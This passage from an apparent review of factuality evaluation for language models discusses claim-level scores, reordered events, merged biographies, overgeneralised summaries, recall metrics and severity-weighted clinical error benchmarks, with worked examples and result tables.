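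DoveScore's average of 65.25 is 8.6 points above AlignScore and 14.8 above FActScore. It is only one point above GPT-4o-mini given the whole text, and slightly below it on the extreme versions. DoveScore's main advantage over GPT-4o-mini is therefore that it can show which events are false or out of order.

The formula helps explain why subtle reordering remains hard to detect. Ten events form 45 pairs, so swapping two neighbouring events lowers the order score by only about 2%. DoveScore weights all pairs equally, as FActScore does with claims, so the penalty is the same whether the swap involves two unrelated errands or puts a patient's recovery before the treatment.

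MontageLie shows that claim checks can miss this kind of error, but it doesn't measure how often models make it, because a language model was instructed to write all the false stories. The only manipulation was changing the order of events. Because the model wrote the events as if they happened in the new order, some texts may state that false order explicitly, with words such as "later", and a splitter could in principle keep such a statement as a claim.

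The models used as checkers are also old, and there appear to be no published results for newer ones. A current model would probably be better at reading the whole text and at sorting events for DoveScore. A better model would not help FActScore, because even a perfect grader would accept every claim in both the true and the false story.

### Two people in one biography

A text can confuse two people without anyone intending to deceive. Chiang and Lee asked a Llama model for a biography of Dick Hanley, a name shared by a swimmer and an American football figure. The model gave the swimmer's year of birth, 1936, and the football figure's year of death, 1970. Wikipedia supports both dates, so the text had a FActScore of 100%, but no Dick Hanley lived from 1936 to 1970.

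To find out how common such mergers were, Chiang and Lee collected 500 names that each belong to several people on Wikipedia. They gave each model five retrieved passages, which could describe different people, and asked for a biography. They then scored the results with FActScore and with a modified version, D-FActScore. The modified version groups the claims that a reader would take to be about one person, finds the real person who best matches each group, and checks the whole group against that person's page alone:

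$$\text{D-FActScore}(y) = \frac{\text{claims that the matched person's page supports}}{\text{all claims in } y}$$

This doesn't penalise a text that clearly describes two people with the same name, because their claims fall into separate groups.

Human annotators scored 100 biographies from each of three models:

| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | People a reader would see, per text | People actually described, per text |
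|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (2023) | 98.3% | 92.1% | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Llama-13b-chat | 94.8% | 78.4% | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Tulu-v2-13b | 91.9% | 83.2% | 1.3 | 1.7 |

Llama beat Tulu by 2.9 points on FActScore but trailed it by 4.8 points on D-FActScore. Chiang and Lee found that Llama was good at copying sentences from the passages, which kept its individual claims accurate, while Tulu was better at telling people apart. Anyone choosing by claim accuracy would have picked Llama, even though it merged different people more often.

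The reversal depends on human annotation, though. When GPT-3.5 and ChatGPT scored the same biographies automatically, Tulu was already half a point ahead on FActScore. The gaps between the two scores were also smaller, 8.9 points for Llama instead of 16.4, so the automatic method seems to have missed some of the mergers.

These rates apply to models from 2023 and earlier and to names chosen for their ambiguity, so most people's biographies would be less prone to the problem. The original FActScore searched only one person's Wikipedia page, which would expose many of these mix-ups, but a checker that searches the whole web could miss them by accepting evidence about anyone with the same name.

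### Conclusions that grow in the summary

Models also state scientific findings more broadly than the source does when asked for an ordinary summary. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts, which were 200 abstracts from leading medical and general science journals and 100 full medical articles.

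The researchers looked for three kinds of broad conclusion. The first was a generic statement, which applies a result to a whole category without a quantity, such as "parental warmth is protective". The second was a result stated in the present tense, which no longer refers only to the people studied. The third was a recommendation to act. They counted a summary as an overgeneralisation if it contained a broad conclusion and the original text did not.

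One abstract concluded that a weekly dose of the diabetes drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. This description omits the time limit, the doses and the comparison with a placebo, and adds a claim about safety that was not in the original conclusion. A grader that searched the web might well find support for Llama's sentence, but one that compared it strictly with the abstract would be more likely to mark it as unsupported.

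For the newer models, the shares of 100 medical abstracts with an overgeneralised summary were:

| Model | Simple request | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71% | 73% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48% | 61% |
| DeepSeek | 29% | 67% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 26% | Not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22% | Not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14% | 8% |

Asking for accuracy made most models more likely to draw broad conclusions, and it nearly doubled the odds of one across the abstract summaries. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that telling a model not to introduce inaccuracies may backfire, as telling people not to think of something does, but they did not test this. Lowering the temperature setting from 0.7 to 0, which makes a model's output less random, cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%.

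The comparison with human writers used 100 medical articles that experts had summarised for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The experts' summaries were not significantly more likely than the articles to contain broad conclusions. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT and DeepSeek combined as in the experts' summaries. The rates would differ by a smaller factor than the odds. If 30% of the experts' summaries had contained a broad conclusion, about 68% of the models' would have. That gap is still large, but these experts were writing for other experts, and press officers or journalists might have done no better than the models.

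The coding was fairly reliable. A third researcher, who did not know which texts came from models, coded 100 texts, and agreement with the original coders ranged from 0.79 to 0.95 on kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. This is partly because the criteria are grammatical. For example, changing "was associated with" to "is associated with" counts as an overgeneralisation, even though many readers would hardly notice the difference. Peters and Chin-Yee also did not judge whether other evidence justified the broader conclusions. Their rates therefore measure how often models went beyond the text they were summarising, rather than how often readers would come away with a false belief. The models date from March 2025 or earlier, and they differed so widely that it would be unwise to assume a rate for current ones.

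### Writing out what a text implies

A defender of claim-level scoring can reply that an implication is just another claim. An evaluator could write out "the trip to the movies led Mike to hit Amy" and mark it false. DoveScore and D-FActScore already do something similar for one kind of implication each. DoveScore checks the order of events, and D-FActScore checks whether all the claims in a group fit one person.

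People can judge implied claims well once someone has written them down. In *Entailed Between the Lines* (2025), six experts judged whether one statement followed from another. The majority's verdict matched the intended label for 94% of implied conclusions and 96% of explicit ones. Inferring what a claim is meant to convey also helps automated systems. Tang and colleagues added this step to existing fact-checkers, along with an estimate of how much the missing information matters. These additions raised the fact-checkers' F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, by up to 16 points on half-true claims.

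Chan and colleagues propose "claim expansion", in which a language model lists the conclusions that readers would probably draw from a statement and a checker tests each one. Suppose the only established fact is that tariffs for France will rise by 10%. The statement that tariffs will rise for "either France or some other European countries" follows logically, but it suggests that other countries might be affected. The list would include this unsupported suggestion, so the statement would score lower.

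The score would then depend on how many conclusions the model listed. A statement with one false implication would score 50% if the model listed two conclusions and 90% if it listed ten. Chan and colleagues don't specify the number, and they warn that the model may invent conclusions or list irrelevant ones. Trivial claims cause the same kind of problem, but it's harder to solve here because the evaluator can't look for the extra claims in the text.

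Finding the right implications often takes outside knowledge. In *Generating Literal and Implied Subquestions to Fact-check Complex Claims* (Chen, Sriram and colleagues, 2022), annotators used professional fact-checkers' explanations to turn political claims into yes-or-no questions. One Facebook post said the American politician Nancy Pelosi had bought Tesla shares the day before the president signed an order on electric vehicles. The implied question was whether this was improper insider trading, and the annotators answered no based on the fact-checkers' explanation.

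A language model given only the claims produced 74% of the questions about their literal content but 18% of the implied ones. When it was also given the fact-checkers' explanations, it produced 95% and 50%. The model is now very old, and a current one would surely do better, but the improvement shows how much the task depended on information outside the claims. Singamsetty and colleagues gave their half-truth detector one or two sentences from a fact-checker's explanation, so the fact-checker had already done much of the detection.

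Even the right context may not contradict any single sentence. *Latent Causal Void* (2026) describes a news article that presented a mayor's speech as the cause of street protests. None of the related articles contradicted it, but together they supplied the missing background. A detection system rated the article as real when given only its text, but as fake when it also considered how the other articles related to it.

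Graders would also disagree about whether a text really implies a given claim:

- In *Towards Effective Rebuttal* (2019), annotators decided whether a speech had made a claim, either openly or by implication. Their average kappa was 0.44, which is only moderate.
- In *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models* (2026), two experts agreed on 85% of their judgements about whether an implied meaning was plausible, but their kappa was only 0.34. Most of the meanings were plausible by design, so the experts would often have agreed by chance.

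The scope of a general statement is likely to be especially contentious. "Children like sweets" can mean some, most or all children. *Generics in science communication* (2026) found that laypeople, scientists and language models interpret such statements differently. A panel of scientists could therefore accept a summary that gives the public the wrong impression, or reject one that the public would understand correctly.

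A language model used as the grader could make the same false inference as the reader. Hu, He and colleagues (2026) found in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* that models often accept conclusions that true fragments suggest but do not establish. A grader with this tendency could mark the false conclusion as supported.

Rejecting every conclusion that the evidence doesn't logically guarantee would avoid that mistake, but it would also rule out some reasonable inferences. For example, Chan and colleagues point out that people who hear that a central bank may raise interest rates reasonably infer that it might not raise them.

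Misleading emphasis is the hardest case to express as a claim. An evaluator could write that the drug review presents strokes as a side issue, but there is no source to check for how much space strokes should get. The right amount depends on how likely and serious strokes are and on who is reading, so two graders could agree on every fact about the drug and still disagree about whether the review is misleading.

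## Measuring what an answer leaves out

An answer can also fail its readers by omitting something they needed. Factual precision doesn't measure such omissions and can even be higher because of them. Suppose an answer contains nine claims that are each 90% likely to be true. Adding a tenth that is 80% likely to be true would lower the expected precision from 90% to 89%. Any claim less likely to be true than the average of the others lowers expected precision, however useful it is.

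Some methods of accounting for omissions score an answer higher the more true facts it contains. Others compare it with a list of facts that a good answer should include, or disqualify it if it avoids the question.

### Rewarding the number of true facts

F1@*K*, which VeriScore adopted from the 2024 paper that introduced SAFE and LongFact, combines precision with a form of recall that reaches 100% at *K* supported claims. For an answer with *S* supported and *N* unsupported claims, as long as *S* is no larger than *K*, it simplifies to

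$$F_1@K = \frac{2S}{S + N + K}$$

The choice of *K* can decide which of two answers wins. Suppose a short answer makes 10 claims, all supported, and a long one makes 40, of which 30 are supported:

| | *K* = 10 | *K* = 13 | *K* = 14 | *K* = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer, precision 100% | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| Long answer, precision 75% | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

The short answer is ahead up to a *K* of 13 and behind from 14 onwards.

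Researchers disagree on how to set *K*. Song and colleagues used the median number of claims in the answers of all the models they tested, while *Only Say What You Know* uses the median number of supported claims. If half the claims in a typical answer are unsupported, the second *K* is about half the first, so two papers can report the same metric with very different targets. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, object that the number of facts a good answer needs depends on the question and the level of detail requested, and can't be inferred from the behaviour of the tested models. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) drops this form of recall for a similar reason and reports the number of supported claims instead.

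The larger problem is that any true fact counts towards *K*, whatever its value. With a *K* of 10, the traveller's ten true claims get a perfect score even though they omit the transit visa.

### Comparing an answer with an expected one

One remedy is to write down what a good answer to each question contains. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde et al., 2026) did this for questions that people might ask the British government about matters such as benefits, taxes and immigration. A language model, Qwen 2.5 72B, wrote 22,066 questions with expected answers from pages on the government's website, gov.uk. The researchers then set each question's *K* to the number of facts in its expected answer.

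This gives every question a sensible target length, but the recall formula still counts supported claims rather than expected facts. If an expected answer has ten facts and a model states five of them twice in different words, it has ten supported claims and its recall is 100%. Majithia and colleagues chose F1@*K* partly to penalise repetition, but the formula does so only if the splitter removes the duplicates.

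The published results suggest that overlap or lenient grading inflated the scores. Without examples in the prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest average F1@*K*, 0.87, although its answers made 16.6 more claims than the expected answers did. An F1 of 0.87 requires a precision of at least 77%. If an expected answer had 10 facts, those facts would have to support about 20 of the model's 27 claims. The grader, Llama 3.1 8B, is a small model and may have accepted claims that the expected answer did not support.

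The researchers also tried to make the models more concise by showing them three sample answers. Six of the 11 models then made fewer claims, and five of those six scored lower. Models declined fewer than 2% of the questions in both versions of the test, so abstention hardly affected the averages.

A stricter form of recall checks the answer for each fact it was expected to include. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026) applied this measure to questions from Cochrane reviews, which survey all the research on a medical question and are widely regarded as the gold standard. The agents had to search the web and write a paragraph-long conclusion. Recall was the share of facts in the review's own conclusions that also appeared in the agent's. Repeating a fact, or adding a true one that isn't in the review's conclusions, does not raise recall.

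To measure precision, Jung and colleagues compared the agent's claims with the whole review. They took the share of claims that the review supported and multiplied it by one minus the share that it contradicted. An agent with six supported, two contradicted and two unresolved claims would score 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48.

An agent that found the Cochrane review could copy its conclusion, so the researchers also ran a "clean-room" version that filtered the review out of the search results. They tested eight systems on 268 reviews published after the models' training data ended. Of these systems, OpenAI's o3-deep-research had the highest clean-room F1, at 0.337, with a recall of 34%. Across all systems and settings, the systems' conclusions left out between 55% and 85% of the expected facts. Newer models did better, and GPT-6.1 Sol reached an F1 of 0.411, but none scored above 0.49 on any measure in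 the clean room.

Ranking the models by precision alone would have given a different order. Without web tools, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a precision of 46% and GPT-5.1 had 37%. But GPT-5.1 covered 38% of the expected facts and Claude Sonnet 4.5 covered 27%, so GPT-5.1 had the higher F1, 0.332 to 0.291.

Omissions were also common when the review was available. OpenEvidence, a service for doctors, covered about half of the expected facts, and Google's AI Overview, which appears above its search results, covered just over a third.

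These figures depend on treating one team's conclusions as the complete list. When the researchers submitted that team's own text as an answer, it scored 0.95, which shows that the scoring is consistent, but a second team of experts could score much lower if they emphasised other findings.

### Giving some facts more weight

An expected answer usually contains both essential facts and minor details. Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025), in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, tested whether existing scores can detect when an essential fact is missing. They had GPT-4o answer 6,733 questions, then told it to make two altered copies of each answer, one without the most important information and one with that information falsified. For a question about which tribe Geronimo belonged to, the original answer said Apache, one copy left out the tribe, and the other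 began by calling him Sioux.

To measure recall, they used a method from research on search engines. GPT-4o extracted a list of facts from documents supplied with each question and labelled each fact either "vital" or merely "okay". For questions with a single correct answer, the results were:

| | Original | Key information removed | Key information falsified |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 82.6% | 82.8% | 76.6% |
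| Recall of all listed facts | 27.7% | 19.1% | 23.5% |
| Recall of vital facts | 52.4% | 27.5% | 36.7% |
| Answers that miss a vital fact | 54.3% | 68.1% | 68.5% |

Removing the answer to the question from a response barely changed FActScore, which went from 83.62% to 83.58% on open-ended questions such as requests for a biography. Recall of vital facts fell by almost half on the single-answer questions, so recall can reveal a missing answer when precision does not.

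Part of that fall may have come from other lost content, though. The copies with missing information had 16.9 claims on average instead of 22.4, so GPT-4o removed more than one fact. Too many facts also seem to have been labeled vital. Questions with one correct answer had 3.1 vital facts on average, and more than half of the unaltered answers failed because they missed at least one.

Jafari and colleagues use a sliding scale instead of labels. A language model rates each expected fact from 1 to 5 for its relevance to the question, *r*, and for how central it is to the topic, *s*. The weight of fact *k* and the weighted recall are

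$$w_k = \frac{r_k - 1}{4} + \frac{s_k - 1}{4}, \qquad \text{weighted recall} = \frac{\text{total weight of the facts covered}}{\text{total weight of all expected facts}}$$

Suppose a list has eleven facts, one rated 5 on both scales and ten rated 2 on both. The first has a weight of 2, and the others have a weight of 0.5 each. An answer that misses only the most important fact has an ordinary recall of 91% and a weighted recall of 71%. Even 71% could still seem like a good score for an answer that is useless without the missing fact. A rule that fails any answer without all the vital facts avoids this problem, but it also fails most answers to broad questions.

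Jafari and colleagues tested six older models and found that they covered the few most important facts more reliably than the full list of expected facts. They also conclude that models generally do much better on precision than on recall, but three of the six models had higher recall than precision on LongFact's prompts. On those prompts, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the wordiest model, covered 44% of the expected facts with 29% precision. GPT-4o mini covered 43% with far fewer claims and 39% precision.

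Precision on biographies was also very low, from 6% to 14%, mostly because the retrieved evidence neither supported nor contradicted a claim. The evidence for each biography yielded only about 11 facts, so many of the unsupported claims could well have been true. A list of facts this short can make an answer look less accurate than it is, and also more complete if the facts the answer omits are missing from the list too.

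### Questions with many good answers

Two people asked which dishes use a certain ingredient could give equally good answers with no dishes in common. Grading them against a fixed list of required facts would lower the score of at least one. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with GAMUT, a benchmark from Meta. It has 1,813 questions that someone wearing smart glasses might ask about an object in view, such as what a dish is and how to prepare it.

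Each question has a structured description of a good answer, which can contain single facts, lists in which every item is required, open lists in which any few items will do, steps whose order matters, and relationships between things. Fixed rules turn this description into separate checks, about 15 per question. For example, an open list of seven dishes becomes one check for naming at least two and seven less important checks, one for each dish. A process gets a check for each step and another for the order. The order check would catch some of the reordering that claim-by-claim scoring misses. Open lists appear in 86% of the questions, so a fixed checklist would have misjudged answers to most of them.

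The checks fall into three tiers of importance. A grader decides whether the answer meets each check, partly meets it, misses it or contradicts it. With *M*, *P*, *S* and *C* as the numbers of checks with each verdict, the score for a tier is

$$\frac{M + 0.5P - 2C}{M + P + S + 2C}$$

An answer that meets four of six checks and misses two scores 67%. If it contradicts one of those two instead, it scores 29%. The final score weights essential content at 60%, valuable additions at 30% and background at 10%.

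Results for four of the 14 models were:

| | GAMUT score | Checks met | Partly met | Missed | Contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.7% | 55.2% | 11.5% | 29.2% | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 53.1% | 45.3% | 13.5% | 38.6% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4o | 34.2% | 29.7% | 12.6% | 54.3% | 3.4% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 5.1% | 14.2% | 9.2% | 68.3% | 8.3% |

All 14 models missed far more checks than they contradicted. GPT-4o left out more than half of the expected content. It contradicted a smaller share of all checks than Gemini 3.1 Pro, but only because it covered less. An evaluator who counted only contradictions would have preferred GPT-4o, even though it contradicted 7.4% of the checks it addressed, compared with 5.8% for Gemini.

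Some of the omissions came from failing to recognise the pictured object rather than from a lack of knowledge, since a model that doesn't recognise a dish can't list its ingredients. When the researchers named the object in the question and removed the picture, GPT-4o gained 22 points. Claude Opus 4.8 gained 7 but fell from third place to fifth.

Gemini 3.1 Pro proposed the questions, drafted the checks and graded the answers, and it also came first. Its grading doesn't seem to explain the result, because Claude Opus 4.8 produced the same ranking when it graded the answers. But both graders used the same checks, so the drafts may still have favoured facts that Gemini models tend to mention. Human annotators revised the drafts, which should have reduced any such advantage.

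GAMUT scores an answer only on what the checks mention, so a false statement about anything else does not lower the score unless it contradicts one of them. An evaluator would still need a measure of precision to find such errors.

### Rejecting evasive answers

Writing a list for every question takes a lot of work, and a less laborious safeguard is to check only whether the answer addresses the request. In *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, three language models judge this before the score becomes final. An answer that fails counts as inaccurate, even if the supplied document supports every word of it. In one example, the request was to summarise the main reasons for a fall in a company's revenue, and the evasive answer was "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue."

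The check lowered the average scores of the nine tested models by 0.4 to 2.9 points. Gemini 1.5 Flash fell from first place to second, behind Gemini 2.0 Flash, but the gap between them was within the margin of error before and after the check.

A small effect could mean that few answers were evasive, or that the check missed many of them. The check disqualifies an answer only if all three graders reject it. The published error rates suggest that each grader alone missed between 63% and 81% of the unsuitable answers in a test set of 450 answers with known labels. Requiring all three to agree can only lower the number caught. The designers accepted this because they wanted to remove only the worst answers and keep the focus on faithfulness. Cheng and colleagues describe the second version of the benchmark, which uses the same prompts with newer graders that may be better at the task.

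Even a perfect check of this kind would catch only answers that avoid the question. An answer that omits one of ten necessary points still addresses the request, so it would pass.

### When checklists reward length

Scores that check for desired content favor longer answers, the opposite of precision's bias. Each added sentence is another chance to satisfy a check, so a writer who doesn't know which content will be checked does best by mentioning everything.

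OpenAI's HealthBench contains 5,000 health conversations and uses grading criteria written by 262 physicians, according to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). A newer test, HealthBench Professional, covers questions from clinicians. In the GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI warns that long answers can raise these scores without being more useful or safer, and it adjusts the scores for length.

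On HealthBench Professional, the adjustment subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, which is 2.37 steps of 500 over the limit. The penalty is therefore 3.5 points, and Astra's score falls from 68.2 to 64.7. On the original HealthBench, the rate is 2.99 points per 500 characters, and the adjustment changes which model is ahead:

| | Average length in characters | Score before adjustment | Score after adjustment |
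|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Professional, GPT-5.5 | 3,818 | 57.2 | 51.8 |
| HealthBench Professional, GPT-6 Astra | 3,185 | 68.2 | 64.7 |
| HealthBench, GPT-5.5 | 2,313 | 58.4 | 56.5 |
| HealthBench, GPT-6 Astra | 1,760 | 56.9 | 58.3 |

Astra gains on the original test because answers shorter than 2,000 characters earn a bonus at the same rate. OpenAI believes that differences between leading models on that test are close to being mostly noise, so neither ranking is strong evidence about which model gives better advice.

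The adjustment treats all text alike, so 500 extra characters of repetition incur the same penalty as 500 characters of warnings about a dangerous drug interaction, although the warnings may add more points than the penalty removes. The size of the penalty also reflects a judgement about how much a reader's time is worth. A doctor between appointments and a patient researching a new diagnosis would probably set it differently. The bonus for brevity makes sense only for answers of roughly normal length. If it applied to answers of any length, an empty answer would gain 15.7 points on the hardest version of HealthBench, where Astra's adjusted score is 36.6.

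### Who decides what an answer needs

Every measure of omission relies on someone's view of what belongs in the answer. In several of these studies, much of that view comes from a language model:

| | Where the expected facts come from | Who decides which matter most |
|---|---|---|
| CitizenQuery | An answer that Qwen wrote from gov.uk | Nobody; all count equally |
| Jung and colleagues | The conclusions of a Cochrane review's authors | Nobody; all count equally |
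| Wanner and colleagues | Documents supplied with the question | GPT-4o |
| Jafari and colleagues | Documents retrieved for the question | A language model |
| GAMUT | Web research by Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini, with revisions by annotators |

Chen and colleagues found that a general pool of human annotators could not improve on the model's drafts, so a small in-house team revised them instead. Majithia and colleagues had three people review 100 of their 22,066 question-answer pairs, which is enough to find common faults but leaves nearly all the pairs unread.

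Experts agree fairly well on whether an answer covers a given fact. In the study by Jung and colleagues, two doctors agreed on this 83% of the time (kappa 0.66). They agreed less often, 69% of the time (kappa 0.52), on whether a review supported, contradicted or did not settle an agent's claim. Recall may therefore be easier to grade than support for claims, once a list of facts exists. But somebody else had written the list these doctors used, and their agreement doesn't show that they would have written the same one.

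Broad questions make such a list especially hard to write. Wanner and colleagues point out that nobody has established whether a person's occupation matters more in a biography than their birthplace or achievements. The expected facts also depend on which documents the evaluator supplies, and an answer that draws on other sources will seem incomplete. Their open-ended questions had almost ten vital facts each. As a result, 87% of the unaltered answers missed at least one. Removing the key information raised that only to 91%, so the test was little help in identifying the worse answers.

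Wanner and colleagues do not specify where the weights should come from, but suggest that they would have to reflect users' preferences. One older proposal, from research on search engines, is to ask several assessors which facts are vital and weight each fact by how many of them call it vital. This records disagreement among assessors, but it measures what they think an average reader needs.

The facts an answer needs may depend on who is asking. Majithia and colleagues note that one gov.uk page can contain different rules for different groups, such as people under 18 and those without British citizenship. They therefore gave each question an imagined asker, with an age, income and region, and wrote the expected answer for that person. Real users often leave such details out. The best reply may then be a question about the user's circumstances, which contains no facts and would score zero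 on F1@*K*.

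## Expert ratings of how serious the errors are

A checklist can show that a medical note omits a drug allergy, but a doctor has to judge how much harm the omission could do. Researchers rarely ask for such judgements. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, cites a review of 30 such studies, only one of which analysed the risk to patients.

### Minor and major errors in clinical notes

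In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 write notes from transcripts of mock consultations with family doctors. They tried 18 setups, mostly different prompts, on 25 consultations each, producing 450 notes. Two doctors from a pool of 50 compared each note with its transcript. They looked for sentences that the transcript did not support, labelled hallucinations, and for clinically relevant statements that the note left out. An error was major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if uncorrected. A senior clinician settled disagreements, so the final counts don't show how often the two doctors differed.

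The last two rows of the table follow from the published totals:

| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences affected | 191 | 1,712 |
| Rate | 1.47% of note sentences | 3.45% of transcript sentences |
| Rated major | 84 (44%) | 286 (17%) |
| Average per note | 0.42 | 3.8 |
| Major errors per note | 0.19 | 0.64 |

Omissions were a little over twice as common as hallucinations by the published rates, but nine times as common per note. The two ratios differ because the omission rate is a share of transcript sentences (110 on average) and the hallucination rate is a share of note sentences (29 on average). Many transcript sentences were presumably greetings and small talk that no note should contain, which makes the omission rate look low.

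Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more likely than omissions to affect a patient's care. That is true when comparing one hallucination with one omission, but omissions were so much more common that they made up 77% of the major errors. Someone who checked only the sentences in the notes would have found an error rate of 1.5% and missed most of the major errors.

The totals set only an upper limit on the share of notes with a major error. Two of the 18 setups produced at least 133 of the 370 major errors in 50 notes. That leaves at most 237 errors, which can have affected at most 237 other notes, so no more than 287 of the 450 notes (64%) contained a major error. For major hallucinations alone, the limit is 19%.

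These averages come from a series of experiments, not a finished product. One setup, which had GPT-4 list the facts in the transcript before writing the note, produced 25 major hallucinations and 47 major omissions in 25 notes. After several rounds of changes to the prompt, another setup produced two major hallucinations and no major omissions. That is a large improvement for the same model, but with only 25 notes, the true rate of major omissions could still be one note in ten. The researchers also refined the prompts on the same kind of mock consultations that they used to measure the improvement. They had a commercial interest in the result too, because everyone who wrote the preprint, *A Framework to Assess Clinical Safety and Hallucination Rates of LLMs* (2024), worked at Tortus AI, and the first prompts came from the team's own product.

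### Harm from missing advice

Omissions also dominate in medical advice. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark from 100 questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford Health Care. They altered the details to protect patients and added ten variants of each case. A 2026 update covers 45 language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. The main results concern 20 of the models and all four tools.

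For each case, the researchers compiled a list of things a doctor might do, such as ordering a blood test or starting a drug. There were 4,249 of these actions in total. Three doctors, at least two of them specialists, independently rated each action from 1 to 9. A high rating means that leaving the action out could harm the patient, and a low one means that carrying it out could. A grading model then compared each system's answer with the list, much as in the completeness checks of other benchmarks, and scored it as follows:

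| Rating | What counts as an error | Severity | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Leaving the action out | Severe | 24 |
| 8 | Leaving the action out | Moderate | 8 |
| 7 | Leaving the action out | Mild | 1 |
| 4 to 6 | Neither | Uncertain | 1/3 |
| 3 | Recommending the action | Mild | 1 |
| 2 | Recommending the action | Moderate | 8 |
| 1 | Recommending the action | Severe | 24 |

Depending on the system, between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases had an error that could cause severe harm. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Wu and colleagues also scored an imaginary system that recommends nothing. It could cause severe harm in 37% of cases, although its empty answers contain no false claims.

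A claim check may miss the danger even when it lies in something the answer recommends. In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to the drug nivolumab, and her doctor asks whether she can continue treatment. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro advised going ahead with extra medication and a slower infusion, and Wu and colleagues present this as the weaker answer. The advice to proceed is neither true nor false, so a check limited to factual claims would not assess it. VeriScore, for example, deliberately leaves advice out. Gemini's answer also included advice to warn the patient that another reaction could be worse, which a claim check would count in the answer's favour.

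The share of omissions is large partly because the grader often counted an action as missing if the answer only implied it. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a competent doctor might arrange without being told. The harm figures therefore apply to a doctor who does exactly what the answer recommends and nothing else.

On actions that were clearly appropriate or inappropriate, the specialists' three ratings were within two points of each other 95.5% of the time. This shows that they agree on what a doctor should do, but it is much weaker evidence that they agree on how bad it would be not to do it. Ratings of 7, 8 and 9 count as agreement on this measure, even though they stand for mild, moderate and severe harm and have weights of 1, 8 and 24. On a stricter measure, which required ratings to be identical or nearly so, agreement was 84%.

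Wu and colleagues called an error severe only if all three raters did, to keep doubtful cases out of the top category. This rule probably makes the severe rates too low. If each rater independently had an 80% chance of recognising a truly severe error, all three would recognise it only 51% of the time. The strict grading of omissions raises the rates, and the results don't show which effect is larger.

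The benchmark's 1,100 tasks also carry only as much information as 116 to 183 independent ones, because results for variants of the same case are correlated. The correlation is between 0.5 and 0.85, which gives a design effect between 6 and 9.5 with 11 versions of each case. Wu and colleagues allow for this by resampling whole cases when they calculate confidence intervals.

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* evaluated an advice tool for African clinics and found a similar contrast between false and missing content. Evaluators judged 1,469 responses and found fabricated or clinically wrong information in 3.4% of them. In one of these, the tool misread "FGC", a doctor's abbreviation for "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision". Five times as many responses, 17%, did not fully address the patient's problems, although most of those came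 close to doing so.

### One dangerous error against ten trivial ones

Severity weighting combines errors of different sizes into one number. If an answer has *n* errors of each severity *s*, and each error of that severity has weight *w*, the total is

$$W = \sum_{s} w_s n_s$$

Suppose two chatbots each write a leaflet for a patient going home from hospital, and each leaflet contains 40 claims. Leaflet A has ten trivial mistakes, such as the wrong floor for the pharmacy. Leaflet B has one mistake, a dose of a blood thinner ten times too high. With the weights from NOHARM:

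| | Errors | Claim error rate | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaflet A | 10 mild | 25% | 10 × 1 = 10 |
| Leaflet B | 1 severe | 2.5% | 1 × 24 = 24 |

Leaflet B's claim error rate is one-tenth of Leaflet A's, but its weighted total is 2.4 times as high. Almost anyone would rather have Leaflet A, so the weighted total seems right here.

The result depends on the weight of 24, which somebody had to choose. With any weight below 10, Leaflet B would again score better. That would be absurd in this example, but it is less clear whether one missed follow-up appointment is worse than ten small errors about side effects, and two sensible doctors could choose different weights.

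Wu and colleagues tried many combinations of weights and chose the lowest ones at which small changes hardly affected the ranking of models. They did not derive the weights from evidence about patients. The rankings from neighbouring combinations had a Kendall's tau of 0.95, which means that they put about 97 or 98 of every 100 pairs of models in the same order. This is good reason to think the ranking doesn't depend on whether a severe error is weighted at 24 or slightly more. It isn't evidence that a severe error is 24 times as bad as a mild one, and a weight of 3 or 500 could produce a different ranking.

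Weighting severe errors heavily also makes a score noisier, because a few rare errors then make up much of the total. Suppose a test finds 100 mild errors and 5 severe ones, all independent. The unweighted total is 105, with a standard error of about 10%. If each mild error counts as 1 and each severe error as 24, the total is 220, with a standard error of about 25%. An evaluator would need roughly six times as many answers to measure the weighted total as precisely.

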